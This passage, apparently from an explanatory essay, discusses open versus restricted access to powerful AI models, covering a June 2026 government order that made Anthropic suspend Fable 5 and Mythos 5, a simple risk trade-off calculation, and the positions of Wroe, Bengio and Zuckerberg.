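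The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 illustrate the worry. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all customers that day. The government may have had a good reason, but defenders around the world lost the models because of one letter and couldn't judge whether the order was justified. The order couldn't have switched off an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

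Suppose spreading access to AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophic misuse over some period, and restricting it lowers that to 3% but creates a new risk of lasting tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, restriction is safer only when the risk of tyranny is below 7%. Nobody can reliably estimate either risk, so people who mostly agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about restriction because they trust their governments to different degrees.

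Wroe replies in Open Forum that the real alternative to open distribution is regulation by accountable, elected governments. He says nobody is proposing unlimited access for governments and very little for everyone else. Most countries allow only licensed people to dispense prescription medicines, but there are so many pharmacists that none of them controls the supply. Governments could similarly open the AI models most capable of hacking to any hospital, university or software maintainer that met published conditions, and let applicants they refused appeal to a court.

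In 2024, Bengio also suggested requiring developers to give outsiders, such as independent scientists and civil society groups, a role in their governance and to tell the public what their models can do. Trusted researchers could examine a model's code under controls that stopped them from copying it. He also pointed out that publishing weights doesn't solve the problem, because the most advanced models are so expensive to train that few organisations can make them. Someone who has downloaded Kimi can keep using it forever, but still depends on Moonshot or another developer for a better model.

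So restricted access needn't mean control by a few, though in practice it might. At present, AI companies decide which defenders to admit to their own programmes, and a government can suddenly overrule them, as it did with the June order. Wroe's answer also offers little to people whose governments are neither elected nor accountable.

### Where the two sides agree

Zuckerberg and Bengio both want several powerful AIs that can check each other, and neither wants a single company or government to own the best one. Zuckerberg says that he shouldn't be the only person deciding how superintelligence is used, and that Meta's independent directors will have to approve its safety criteria for releases. Both sides also want to repair critical systems before attackers can exploit them. Anthropic, which restricted Mythos Preview, says it wants to make models of that class generally available once it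 has strong enough safeguards.

Their main disagreement is about what to do while nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Zuckerberg would usually release it and adjust if harm appeared, whereas Bengio would wait for evidence that it was safe. Zuckerberg's approach is defensible against the risk of most computer attacks, because people can restore a damaged network and learn from the attack. Bengio's is much more convincing when a model might help someone engineer a biological virus, since the first sign of a mistake could be an epidemic. A government could follow both by leaving most AI widely available and restricting the few abilities that would help someone cause irreversible harm.
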